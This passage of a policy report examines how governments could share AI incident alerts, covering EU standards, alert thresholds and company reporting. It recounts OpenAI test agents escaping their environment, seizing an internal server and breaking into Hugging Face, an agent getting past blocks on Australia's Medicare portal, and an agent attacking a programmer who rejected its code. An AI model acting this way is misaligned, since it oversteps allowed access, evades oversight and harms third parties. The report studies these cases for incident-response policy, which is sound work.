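As of October 2026 the other AI Act standards were still in development. iTeh Standards, a commercial catalogue, gave planned publication dates for three of them in entries from mid-2026: *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging. Standards bring the presumption of conformity only once they are cited, so the table adds two estimates of when citation might follow publication. One assumes three months, as for EN 18286, and the other assumes 0.7 years, which CEN-CENELEC report as the Commission's average in 2026.

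| Standard | Planned publication | Cited, if it takes 3 months | Cited, if it takes 0.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 12 January 2027 | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| Risk management | 30 March 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Logging | 30 May 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and postponed those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, until 2 August 2028. The recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons for the change.

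The Commission first proposed starting the duties once the standards were available. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* reports, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready. On the slower estimate, the risk management and logging standards would be ready just after the first of those dates. Even on the faster estimate, a company would have only three to five months to implement them.

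The gap is larger for general-purpose models, which power most AI agents. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them, and it instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice. European Parliament Research notes that companies that follow the code do not gain the presumption of conformity. The EU process is therefore most advanced for products like recruitment software, while work on the models behind the break-ins of 2026 has hardly begun.

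A finished standard can also leave open the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. The risk management draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to a project page from the German standards body DIN. Two companies could both comply while one accepted ten times as much risk as the other. A customer or foreign regulator would still need to ask each company what level it had chosen, even though both followed the same standard.

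Outsiders find this process difficult to follow. Someone complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that JTC 21's agendas and minutes are not public. In a letter on the case, the Ombudsman called such issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Ombudsman took the matter up with the Commission in November 2026 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Reading a draft can also cost money. DIN sells the German and English version of *AI Risk Management* (2026) from €173.40.

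The Commission accepts that the system is too slow. In October 2026 it proposed reforms that it says would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, partly by using outside specifications and interim drafts. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* adds that companies could read standards developed under EU law for free. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports that the Commission expects companies to save about €300 million a year. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. Even four years is a long time in AI. A standard requested when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have arrived in November 2026.

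### Global standards, company reports and joint tests

Outside the EU, the main forum is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI, and independent auditors can certify that a company follows it. The committee has also published a common vocabulary and guidance on managing risk. It publishes steadily, but often on subjects that have little to do with emergencies. NISO's *New and Emerging Specs Standards July 2026* (2026), for example, lists a new document with advice on training machine-learning models more efficiently.

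These standards are voluntary unless a government or a customer requires them, and the EU is wary of borrowing them. The Commission's 2025 request allows European drafters to use ISO and IEC texts only where these fit the AI Act's definitions, aims and obligations. A company can manage AI well from its shareholders' point of view and still sell a product that harms other people. The draft European standard on risk management deals with that kind of harm, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does little to show compliance with the Act.

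The G7 countries have tried to harmonise what companies disclose. In 2023 they agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named the Hiroshima process after that year's summit. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD's review found that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, and that few other firms had tools for marking AI-generated content.

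The companies are easier to compare because they all answer the same questions, but they answer in their own words and nobody inspects their work. An official could learn from the reports that a company has an incident procedure, but not whether it would work if an incident happened at night.

AI safety institutes have gone further and run the same tests together. Their international network began work in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one of Meta's Llama models as a trial. A second exercise, in February 2025, added Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea, but the United States did not take part. Led by Singapore, the participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, including French and Telugu, to see whether the models would refuse requests to help with crime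 or breach someone's privacy. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. So did the reliability of the scoring, because the AI system that marked the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

The same group tested AI agents in a third exercise in 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants said they focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored, because the methods were so new.

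These results are useful but modest. If two institutes can't yet be sure they would mark the same answer the same way, their governments are not ready to accept each other's certificates. The exercises may have been more valuable for introducing the technical staff to one another, which would also help in a crisis. That benefit doesn't extend to China, which is not in the network.

### The Hassabis proposal

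In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body for the most capable AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that the American securities industry funds and the US government oversees. AI companies would fund the new body, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being offered in the United States.

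TechCentral, a South African technology publication, reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a government agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

This would harmonise safety tests by a different route from the EU's. The United States would set one test and rely on the size of its market to spread it, instead of negotiating with other governments. This would avoid years of drafting, but African governments, for example, would have no say in a body that could decide which models reach them.

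Hassabis wants the tests to apply to every frontier model wherever it comes from, but he doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Access to the US market would give that body some leverage over a company that wants to sell there, but much less over one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, as Zhipu AI did with what was then its latest model. American cloud providers could refuse to host an untested model, but users could still run it on their own machines or in another country.

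Beijing would most plausibly have to run its own tests and compare methods with Washington. The dialogue the two governments agreed on in September leaves room for this. But this would be mutual recognition between rivals, and even allies took two decades to recognise each other's medicine inspections.

### Whether common standards reduced harm in banking

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, warns in the same article that a standard without penalties is only a suggestion. He says the Basel Committee, which writes international rules for banks, succeeded because breaking its rules had real consequences. Banking is a good field for testing this claim because its common standards are decades old and economists have studied them closely.

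In 1988 the Basel Committee, then drawn from a dozen rich countries, agreed that a bank's capital should equal at least 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A working paper the committee published in 1999 found that the average ratio at major banks in the main industrial countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since investors and national regulators were also pressing banks to hold more capital.

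Harmonised banking rules did not prevent the 2008 crisis. They treated highly rated mortgage securities as fairly safe, which encouraged many banks to hold them, and those banks lost money at the same time. A common standard can therefore lead everyone to overlook the same risk. An AI safety test that every developer trains its models to pass would carry a similar danger.

In 2011, the economists Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied a related set of standards, the Basel principles for supervising banks. Across more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries, they found no robust link between how well a country complied and how far its banks were from insolvency. The principles may still have helped, because assessors' scores are only a rough measure of what supervisors do, and countries with fragile banks may try harder to comply, which would hide any benefit.

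Wheeler is therefore partly right. The Basel Committee has no legal power of its own, and its rules changed what banks did because national regulators enforced them. The evidence that banks held more capital is much stronger than the evidence that the rules made a crisis less likely. AI standards have a further disadvantage because there is no agreed measure of AI safety comparable to the capital ratio.

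### What a response needs to share

A crisis response needs far less harmonisation than a product market. In the hospital case, the company in State A notices its agent at hour 10. State A then has to reach the right people in States B and C, tell them the type and severity of the problem, and give them something to search for in their own systems. Four shared items would cover this.

| Shared item | Smallest useful version | What happens without it |
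|---|---|---|
| Contact details | One staffed desk in each country, with a number that someone has tested | The warning sits in an embassy inbox until morning |
| Incident categories | A short list, such as "AI agent acting without authorisation" | State B sends the call to its data protection office |
| Severity scale | A few levels with an example of each | State C treats the warning as routine |
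| Log format | Times in one time zone, model version, operator, network addresses contacted | State C can't tell whether its own fault is connected |

Contact details are the most urgent item, because the others are useless without them and exchanging them takes almost no effort. Governments can keep their own categories and severity scales if they draw up a table beforehand that maps one country's to another's. The American and Singaporean example suggests this could take months rather than years. Nuclear regulators grade events on a common scale from 0 to 7, even though their domestic licensing systems are quite different.

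Logs take the most preparation, because companies have to record the information before anything goes wrong. A full common format would let investigators merge records automatically, but a few fields would be enough on the first day. If the company can list the network addresses its agent contacted, and when, technicians in State C can check them against their own records within minutes.

Of the ten subjects in the European Commission's standardisation request, only three would directly help a response at hour 10: logging, human oversight and quality management. Human oversight would help because the Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, and quality management because Article 17 requires a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The other seven, such as data quality and accuracy, matter mainly before hour 0.

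One could reasonably object that this list is too short, because a response also depends on a few domestic rules. If State A has never required its companies to keep logs or to build in a way to stop their agents, it can call State B promptly but will have nothing useful to tell it. The two states' rules don't have to be identical.

The EU's forthcoming logging standard may not fill the gap either. It supports the duties on high-risk systems, and an agent that a company uses to write software may not be one. The agent in the hospital's network could have complied fully with European law even if its developer had not kept the records that State C would ask for.

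## Deciding which incidents trigger an international alert

Even if the company in State A has kept perfect logs, officials still have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to alert a foreign government. They need an alert threshold beforehand, because debating it during the incident would waste time. The United States and China have not published one for their channel. Several existing rules could serve as models, although most cover when companies should report to their own authorities, and only a few cover when governments should warn each other.

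### The choices behind a threshold

The choice with the largest effect is whether harm must already have happened before an alert is triggered. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the OECD calls an event that leads to actual harm an "incident" and one that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both, meaning events that "did or could have caused harm".

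A threshold that requires actual harm is easier to check and produces fewer false alarms. But it works badly when the people who detect a danger have no way to observe the harm that follows. For example, a developer may notice within a day that someone has stolen its model's weights, but never learn what the thief did with them. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, expect governments to hear of such cases only after severe and irreversible harm has spread.

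Governments also have to decide what counts as one incident. A faulty chatbot can give the same dangerous advice to ten thousand people. Treated as a single incident, this may be serious enough for an alert, even though no individual case would be. But officials can only group cases if someone notices the connection, which is often difficult. More than a third of recent entries in the public AI Incident Database have no known developer, so nobody can check whether they share a cause.

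A threshold can rest on numbers or on judgement. A numerical threshold is quick to check, but one set at 50 deaths excludes an incident with 49. Judgement can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, but people judge the same incident differently. When researchers at MIT compared severity ratings from a language model with ratings from people, the ratings differed 20 per cent of the time.

Finally, every threshold trades missed alerts against false ones. Let p be the chance that an incident really needs a foreign response, M the cost of failing to warn about one that does, and F the cost of an unnecessary warning. Warning is worthwhile if the expected cost of silence, p × M, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p) × F. That is the case when

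p > F / (F + M).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm wastes $100,000 of officials' time and a missed alert costs $9.9 million. Governments should then warn each other whenever the chance that an incident needs a warning is above 1 per cent. But about 99 in 100 of the incidents just above that threshold will not need one, and staff who receive so many false alarms may stop acting on real alerts. A false alarm therefore costs more than the time it wastes.

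Governments can ease this problem by having two alert levels, a simple message to share information, which requires little evidence, and a request for joint action, which requires more. However, officials can argue about which level applies. In 2018 the international humanitarian agencies replaced their three-level system for disasters with a single decision on whether to scale up.

### What three existing laws count

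The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough for an incident to qualify, but there is no other numerical threshold, and companies must judge for themselves what is "serious". A disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious, so a hospital computer outage that is fixed after a day might not qualify on that ground, even if it caused chaos.

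California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, became law in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". An analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly shows that any death or bodily injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or from loss of control of a model. The much higher figures the law is known for, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, define a "catastrophic risk". They affect the duty to report only for a third kind of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

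A fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues at one point write that property damage also counts after a theft of weights, but the Assembly's analysis mentions only death and bodily injury. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes from "catastrophic risk" any harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. Lawyers could dispute whether this exclusion applies to an agent that breaks into a network with ordinary hacking tools.

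The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on computer failures at banks and other financial firms, relies much more on numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident passes the client threshold if it affects more than 10 per cent, or more than 100,000, of the clients who use a service, as Advisera's *Article 9* sets out. The geographical threshold is an impact in two or more member states, according to Springlex's *Article 9 Materiality thresholds for determining major incidents*. Other thresholds include a duration of more than 24 hours, more than two hours' downtime for a service that supports critical functions, and costs above €100,000.

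Under Article 8, a major incident must affect a critical service and pass at least two thresholds, although a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses counts without a second threshold. One purpose, according to the recitals on EurLexa, a legal website, is to prevent contagion across the financial sector, which helps to explain why the client threshold has both a percentage and an absolute number. A savings bank with 8,000 clients passes it when an incident affects 801 of them. For a bank with 10 million clients, 10 per cent would be a million people, but the absolute number applies at just over 1 per cent.

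DORA also requires firms to treat two or more incidents as one if they have the same apparent cause, occur within six months and would together be major. Firms check for this every month, although *chapter ii* of the regulation exempts the smallest. Springlex's *Article 10 High materiality thresholds for determining significant cyber threats* (2024) sets a separate threshold for threats that have not caused damage but are highly likely to. Reporting these threats is voluntary, which is a sensible compromise when the evidence is still weak.

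### How health and nuclear officials decide

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations contains a test that tells a government when to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). It starts with four diseases that countries must always report, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For anything else that might matter internationally, officials answer four questions:

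1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two of the four answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO. Of the 16 possible combinations of answers, 11 lead to notification. Only one would if all four answers had to be yes. The combinations are not equally likely, but the test clearly favours over-reporting to under-reporting.

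A cluster of deaths from an unexplained lung disease is serious and unusual, so a country must report it even before a laboratory has identified the germ. Reporting is also a much smaller step than declaring an international emergency, which the WHO's director-general does later, with advice from an expert committee. A government can give an early warning without claiming that the world faces a crisis.

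An AI version could have a similar structure. The list of incidents that countries always report might include the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and the question about travel and trade might become whether other countries are likely to block the system. The question about unusual events would work less well. Health officials have more than a century of records to compare an outbreak with, but almost everything an AI agent does wrong in 2026 is unusual. Officials would answer yes nearly every time, so a yes to just one other question would trigger an alert.

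Under the nuclear rules, an event's severity rating is separate from the duty to notify other countries. Officials explain events to the public using the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident). The duty to notify comes from a convention that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident and four years before the scale existed. The duty applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety.

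The Fukushima accident of 2011 shows why it is unwise to wait for a severity rating before issuing an alert. The Japanese authorities first rated the accident at level 4, then raised the rating to level 5 six days later and to level 7 only after a month. Neighbouring countries needed to know on the first day. Officials could warn other countries as soon as an AI incident might affect them, and agree on its severity later.

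The rules give very different results for the invented hospital case. The table assumes that nobody has been hurt by hour 10. It applies the tests for finance, health and nuclear accidents by analogy, since none of them covers an AI agent in a hospital.

| Rule | Would the hospital case qualify? |
|---|---|
| AI Act | Probably not for the outage, if the hospital can restore its systems; possibly if the agent read patients' records |
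| SB 53 | No, unless damage exceeds $1 billion or the agent dangerously deceived its developer |
| DORA | Yes, if States B and C are both EU members and their faults are connected, because downtime has exceeded two hours |
| Health regulations | Yes, from hour 6, because the outage is serious and unexplained |
| Nuclear convention | Yes, as soon as State A knows, because the effects have crossed a border |

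The two AI laws are the least likely to produce a warning, partly because they have a different purpose. But a government that copied their definitions into a crisis agreement would hear about the hospital late or never.

### An eight-part test for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues, working through the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, tried to combine these models into one test for AI. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept eight. One consideration they dropped was whether anyone had intended the incident, because officials can rarely establish this in the first hours and need to respond either way.

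An official applies the criteria in order, then escalates the case, issues an alert, or discards it. Escalation calls for an international response, and an alert means sharing information or offering support.

| | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Is the system within the test's scope? | If not, discard |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop the system? | If so, escalate at once |
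| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, add up the harm from the related incidents |
| 5 | Is the harm of a recognised kind, and at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or does stopping its spread across borders need action abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Has the incident done irreversible damage with consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
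| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

Under criterion 4, incidents count as related only if they happen within about 30 days of each other when they share a technical component, 60 days when they involve similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days when unrelated models behave in the same harmful way. These periods are much shorter than DORA's six months.

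The team then tried the test on ten real or alleged incidents. Five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

| Incident | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| People used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve jurisdictions |
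| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders, with deaths |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Sign of worse to come |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
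| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later attacked a school | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A linked network of websites fed propaganda into AI training data | Escalate | Combined severity |

The ricin case shows how one unknown fact can change the result. The suspect was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that he had used AI, so the team discarded the case at criterion 1. If a chatbot had given him expert-level help, the team would have escalated the case immediately under criterion 3. His chat history would probably show whether it had, but only the Indian authorities and the AI company could check. Discarding the case also seems to break the team's own instruction to keep a case open while its cause is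 uncertain. The team wonders whether the test needs a "hold for investigation" result.

Two other results have similar problems. The team discarded the military case because it was military, although criterion 2 excludes no field of activity and the team itself estimated that the case was the most severe of the ten. Following criterion 2 as written would have produced six escalations, two alerts and two discards. For the Grok images, the detailed results give a combined severity of 3, which is too low to escalate on severity alone, but elsewhere the paper gives 4 to 5. The case escalates either way because so many countries were affected. Still, if the test's designers couldn't settle on one score with plenty of time, officials in different countries will find it harder when they have to score an incident quickly at night.

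The exercise was useful for finding such flaws, but it is weak evidence that the test works. The team applied its own criteria to a small set of incidents, which it had chosen partly to explore difficult cases, and had no independent verdicts to compare its results with. Two of the five escalations come from the same Russian operation. Half the cases escalated, but a government can't infer from this how many calls to expect in a normal month, which it would need to know to decide how many people to employ. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged differently, and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

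### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues compare their criteria with existing laws and identify four features of a rule that can cause officials to miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers its model weights have been stolen need not report the theft itself as a critical safety incident until it leads to death or injury. The gap is smaller for companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, because they commit to reporting serious security breaches, including stolen weights.

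Another problem is judging each incident by itself. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might reach level 2 or 3 on the severity scale, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule for adding the images together. DORA has such a rule for banks, but copying it would be hard because a bank can see all its own failures, while no AI company can see its competitors'. In the Russian case, even data from every developer would not have been enough, since intelligence services and journalists found the connections.

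Legal wording can also be impossible to apply in a hurry. A company would need a lawyer, and perhaps a court, to decide whether an agent's access to hospital records breaches "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. One could be that an agent has opened more than 1,000 patient records without permission. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but an engineer could check within minutes whether it had been crossed.

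The last feature is treating a continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since they live in many countries, criterion 6 would be met every week. Governments would then either declare a permanent emergency, which they would soon ignore, or issue no alert even if the harm got much worse.

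Gomez and colleagues propose watching for changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day and investigates when losses rise well above the usual level. To do the same for AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set the increase that triggers an alert. They are still at the beginning of this process. OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users, while Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. These two figures don't show which company's users are worse off.

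The proposal is better than a permanent alert, but it has weaknesses. Using today's rate as the baseline treats today's harm as normal. If a company doubles its users and the rate stays at 0.07 per cent, twice as many people may be in trouble without triggering an alert. If a company gets better at recognising distressed users, its rate will rise even if users are no worse off, so it would have a reason not to improve detection. Officials would therefore need to track the number of people as well as the rate, and to know when a company has changed its method.

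### The hospital case, criterion by criterion

At hour 6, officials in State B can't tell whether the outage meets criterion 1, because they don't yet know what caused it. If they follow the written instructions, they keep the case open and investigate, but if they follow the ricin example, they discard it.

At hour 10, the company in State A can confirm that its agent was involved. Criterion 2 is no obstacle. Criterion 3 depends on whether the developer has a confirmed ability to stop the agent. Read literally, the developer has no such ability until someone has tried, so the case escalates at once. If the company switches the agent off within minutes and checks that it has stopped, criterion 4 makes no difference unless a related incident has occurred in recent weeks.

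Under criterion 5, a few hours without computers would probably rate level 3 if no patient was harmed. A death in a diverted ambulance would raise it to level 4 or 5. Criterion 6 depends on whether the fault in State C has the same cause. If it does, harm has occurred in two countries and the case escalates. If the fault is unrelated and the agent has stopped, nothing is still spreading. Criterion 7 would matter only if permanent damage, such as deleted records, had consequences outside State B. Criterion 8 does trigger an alert, because the agent could easily have caused a death and other companies' agents might fail in the same way.

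| Missing fact | Who is likely to know first | How it changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was involved | The company in State A | Without it, State B may discard the case |
| Whether the agent can be stopped | The company in State A | If nobody has confirmed it, escalate |
| Whether a patient died or suffered lasting harm | The hospital in State B | If so, escalate |
| Whether State C's fault has the same cause | State C, using the company's logs | If so, escalate |

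Officials need to know what caused the fault in State C to decide whether to escalate, but State C can't find the cause until somebody tells it what to look for. State A should therefore send a simple alert as soon as it has network addresses to share, even if it hasn't finished working through the criteria.

State B has a similar reason to act at hour 6. Health officials in its position would report the event as unexplained, and State B could ask other governments whether they are seeing anything similar. Such enquiries would often concern ordinary faults, like the November 2026 outages that the US homeland security secretary linked to superintelligence. But a private question to a few technical desks takes little effort, and it would reach State A four hours before the company notices its agent.

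## Getting the facts from companies to governments

State A cannot warn States B and C or give them the network addresses they need until the company hands those addresses over. The company's records show which model was running, what task it had and which systems it contacted. A victim sees only the activity on its own network, and a government usually sees neither that activity nor the company's records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, observes that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

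Outsiders also depend on the company for information after an incident. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) studied two of the 2026 agent incidents without access to the agents' full transcripts, relying on accounts that others had selected, summarised and in places redacted.

Before a company can report odd behaviour, someone there has to notice it, and someone with enough authority has to decide that it matters. The company then sends a first report, corrects it in later updates, and preserves its logs so that independent investigators can check its account. In two cases from 2026, this process failed at different steps.

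### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
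| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe |
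| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's staff and tools had detected trouble several times before the attack, so the main failure was in escalating it internally. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

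OpenAI was much quicker to report a software flaw. On 6 July, a day after staff found the compromised server, it told the software's maker about the weakness the agents had used. Security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades and know whom to contact. OpenAI's procedure for misbehaving agents was much less developed. It is now writing one that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

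The companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It then learned that they had already been cancelled, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server's address in its own investigation. The two companies had been in contact three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim. If they had compared network addresses on 17 July, they might have found the link that day.

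OpenAI says its new monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The company estimates, with hindsight, that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff received the 27 June alert and let the test continue, so a faster alert would have helped only if they had also had clearer instructions.

### When the clock starts

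Legal deadlines are meant to stop companies from holding back such information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models with SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table adds the deadlines' starting points and the longer deadlines, both taken from the texts of the code and SB 53. For the RAISE Act, it uses the governor's office's description from the signing in December 2025.

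| | Deadline for the first report | Clock starts when the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | discovers the incident or, for the 24-hour limit, the danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
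| RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred | Not yet in force |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News, a New York broadcaster, reported in October. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A company that rejects the code must therefore still report serious incidents, but it has no fixed deadline.

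The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. Suppose a monitoring tool flags something on Monday, engineers trace it to one of the company's agents on Tuesday, and lawyers conclude on Thursday that it is a reportable incident, each at noon. A 72-hour limit would expire on Thursday if it ran from the alert, on Friday if from the engineers' discovery, and on Sunday if from the lawyers' conclusion.

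None of these deadlines would have sped up disclosure in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, faster than nearly all of them require, but ten days had already passed since the first intrusion. OpenAI may not have had to report the attack at all. California said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lawyers could also dispute whether the EU rules applied, because those rules cover models on the European market and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

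Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese regulations also require companies to report incidents, and that official guidance from 2025 sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity. The US-China channel can therefore draw on some domestic reporting in both countries, which Triolo considered a precondition. But in the US, individual states impose the reporting duties, while federal officials would speak to Beijing.

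### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took 84 days to tell his government about the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of OpenAI's email. The delay was 83 days if both dates are in the same country's time. Shared logs need a single time zone to avoid small discrepancies like this one.

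Documents presented to the Australian parliament in November show what took up the time. The table uses the Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Stage | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI records it internally | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | to 10 September | at least 29 days |
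| Until someone there reads the email | to 11 September | 36 hours |
| Until the agency tells the national cyber intelligence service | to 15 September | 4 days |
| Until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear | to 19 September | 4 days |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second stage. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The breach would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack, and a company that had done no such review would have had nothing to report.

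A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it a reason not to look for one, unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents. OpenAI asked California in August to add such a duty to SB 53, covering models in training and testing, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI has already begun this monitoring, so the duty would require little extra of it while binding its competitors too, though that isn't a reason to reject the idea. The alternative is to start the deadline when the company should have known, but regulators and companies could then argue for years about what staff should have concluded from an alert like the one on 27 June.

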